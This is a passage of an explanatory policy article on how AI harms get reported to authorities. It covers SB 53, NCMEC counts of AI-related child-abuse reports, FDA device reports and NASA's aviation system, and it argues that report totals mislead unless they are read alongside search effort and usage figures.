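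Signatories to the Code should look for incidents, for example by checking police and media reports and by telling users and others how to report them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, but Meta refused. Reports under all these rules go to officials, who have no general duty to publish them.

From January 2027, however, California's emergency office must produce a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" on the incidents it has reviewed. A yearly total would be natural to include, though the law does not expressly require one. The office must leave out anything that would endanger trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

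If that number is zero, it will be fairly good evidence that no developer knew of a catastrophe that met the definition, but it will add little because people would probably have heard of such a catastrophe already. It will be almost worthless as evidence about ordinary misuse. Suppose 10,000 harmful misuse events occur in a year and one in a million meets the definition. The expected number of reports is 0.01, so there is a 99% chance of none. With 100,000 events, the chance is still 90%.

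### Two reporting systems that already receive AI cases

A large number of reports can be as misleading as zero reports. When online companies become aware of apparent child sexual abuse material, US law requires them to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). The law does not require them to look for it, so companies that search harder report more.

NCMEC received about 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, about 67,000 in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. It told Bloomberg that the vast majority of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had scanned material it collected to train AI models and compared it with codes of known abuse images. The increase therefore does not show that criminals made at least 15 times as much abuse material with AI in 2025 as the year before.

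Most of the 2025 total therefore reflects existing images that Amazon found in its data before training, not misuse of AI models. NCMEC also said it could not act on Amazon's reports because the company had not disclosed where the images came from. Amazon was right to scan its data, and a company that skipped this step would have reported nothing and looked better. Excluding Amazon's reports would give a more useful count of possible misuse, but that count would still depend on how carefully the other companies searched.

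Another difficulty is that report counts depend partly on how a company groups and reviews content. WIRED reported in December 2025 that OpenAI sent NCMEC 947 reports about 3,252 pieces of content in the first half of 2024, and 75,027 reports about 74,559 pieces in the first half of 2025. Reports rose 79-fold but content rose only 23-fold, because OpenAI had previously put several images in one report. Anthropic's published figures have a similar problem with units. OpenAI attributed the growth partly to more users, more ways to upload images and a greater capacity to review cases. Its transparency page now lists 126,597 reports for the first half of 2026.

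OpenAI reports child abuse material hundreds of times as often as it refers potential violence to the police. This does not show that abuse material is hundreds of times as common, because OpenAI must report any apparent abuse image but refers potential violence only when it judges that someone is in imminent danger.

Medical devices that contain AI, by contrast, have very few reports. The FDA requires manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions, usually within 30 days. Hospitals have narrower duties, and doctors and patients report voluntarily. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic et al., 2025) found 943 reports in the FDA's device database for 823 such products cleared between 2010 and 2023. A handful of devices accounted for nearly all the reports.

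Most of the devices therefore had no reports, but this does not show they were safe. If software fails to mark a tumour on a scan, the radiologist may miss it too, and months later the case looks like an ordinary missed diagnosis. A glucose meter that gives an absurd reading is much easier to report. Babic and colleagues argue that the FDA's system suits physical devices better than software, which may fail only for some groups of patients or become less accurate as hospitals change how they work.

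The FDA's reporting form was also not designed to show how often doctors used each device. A device with no reports may be excellent, or it may be unused. AI providers could avoid this problem by publishing how much people use their models alongside any count of incidents.

### Proposals for better reporting

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned from a group of academics and policy experts, recommends combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary ones from people who use AI systems. It suggests starting with a narrow set of harms and widening it as the government gains experience. SB 53 partly follows this advice by also letting the public report critical safety incidents to the emergency office.

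Outside reports would be most useful for harms that people can see and connect to a model, such as Grok's images. They would not have revealed Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT unless she had shown them to someone. California's channel also excludes ordinary fraud. The state could accept reports of lesser harms without promising to investigate each one. It would then learn about some patterns of misuse earlier, but it would need staff to read many poor reports.

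A new office that has never handled such reports can reasonably start with a narrow definition, but if the definition stays narrow for years, the office will have little to learn from.

One model for protected reporting is the confidential aviation system NASA has run since 1976, through which pilots, air traffic controllers and others can describe mistakes and near misses. NASA removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally does not penalise someone who promptly reports an unintentional violation. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA has collected many reports of problems that never led to a crash, but it warns that the number of reports cannot be used to measure how common a problem is.

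Such protection might encourage people who monitor misuse to report mistakes. For example, a reviewer at an AI company could report a dangerous account that colleagues had dismissed or a classifier that had stopped working. SB 53 protects certain employees who warn of catastrophic risks. Its protections probably would not cover a reviewer worried about one violent user, because a single user with a gun is unlikely to meet the law's definition of catastrophe.

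Companies may need some protection too. Jung notes that, paradoxically, a provider that searches for dangerous conversations may bear more legal responsibility than one that never looks. It can face a negligence claim if it stays silent and a privacy claim if it reports. A cautious lawyer might advise such a company to search less, which would leave it with fewer cases to report.

Complete immunity would go too far, since it could leave the Tumbler Ridge families without a remedy even if OpenAI had been careless. In the US, courts generally cannot use the safety analyses that hospitals send to specialist patient-safety organisations, but patients can still obtain their medical records. An AI law could similarly protect a company's report about a near miss while still letting courts examine the chat logs and the original decision. Jung wants companies to keep a tamper-proof record of who made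 each decision and why.

Companies could also send difficult cases to an organization other than the police. NCMEC already acts as an intermediary for child abuse material, and a similar body for threats of violence could employ psychologists and compare warnings from several companies. It might have connected a ChatGPT account with messages on Discord, which neither company could do alone. But it would also hold sensitive information about many people who had done nothing wrong, and a weak report from one company could look stronger than it was beside a report from another.

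OpenAI has described a smaller step, a feature that lets adults choose a trusted contact for the company to notify if the user may need support. This could help someone in distress without involving the police. It is less suitable for planned violence, because the contact may be one of the people in danger.

All these proposals trade some privacy for safety, but publishing totals trades very little. Every six months, a provider could publish the number of accounts it had flagged for violence, banned, investigated further and referred to the police, as well as its number of users and any change in its rules. No reader could identify a user from these figures if the provider combined the smallest categories. If OpenAI had published them for the first half of 2025, the Tumbler Ridge account would have been counted among the bans without a referral. Outsiders would not have known whose account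 it was, but they could have asked how many others there were and why OpenAI had not told the police about them.
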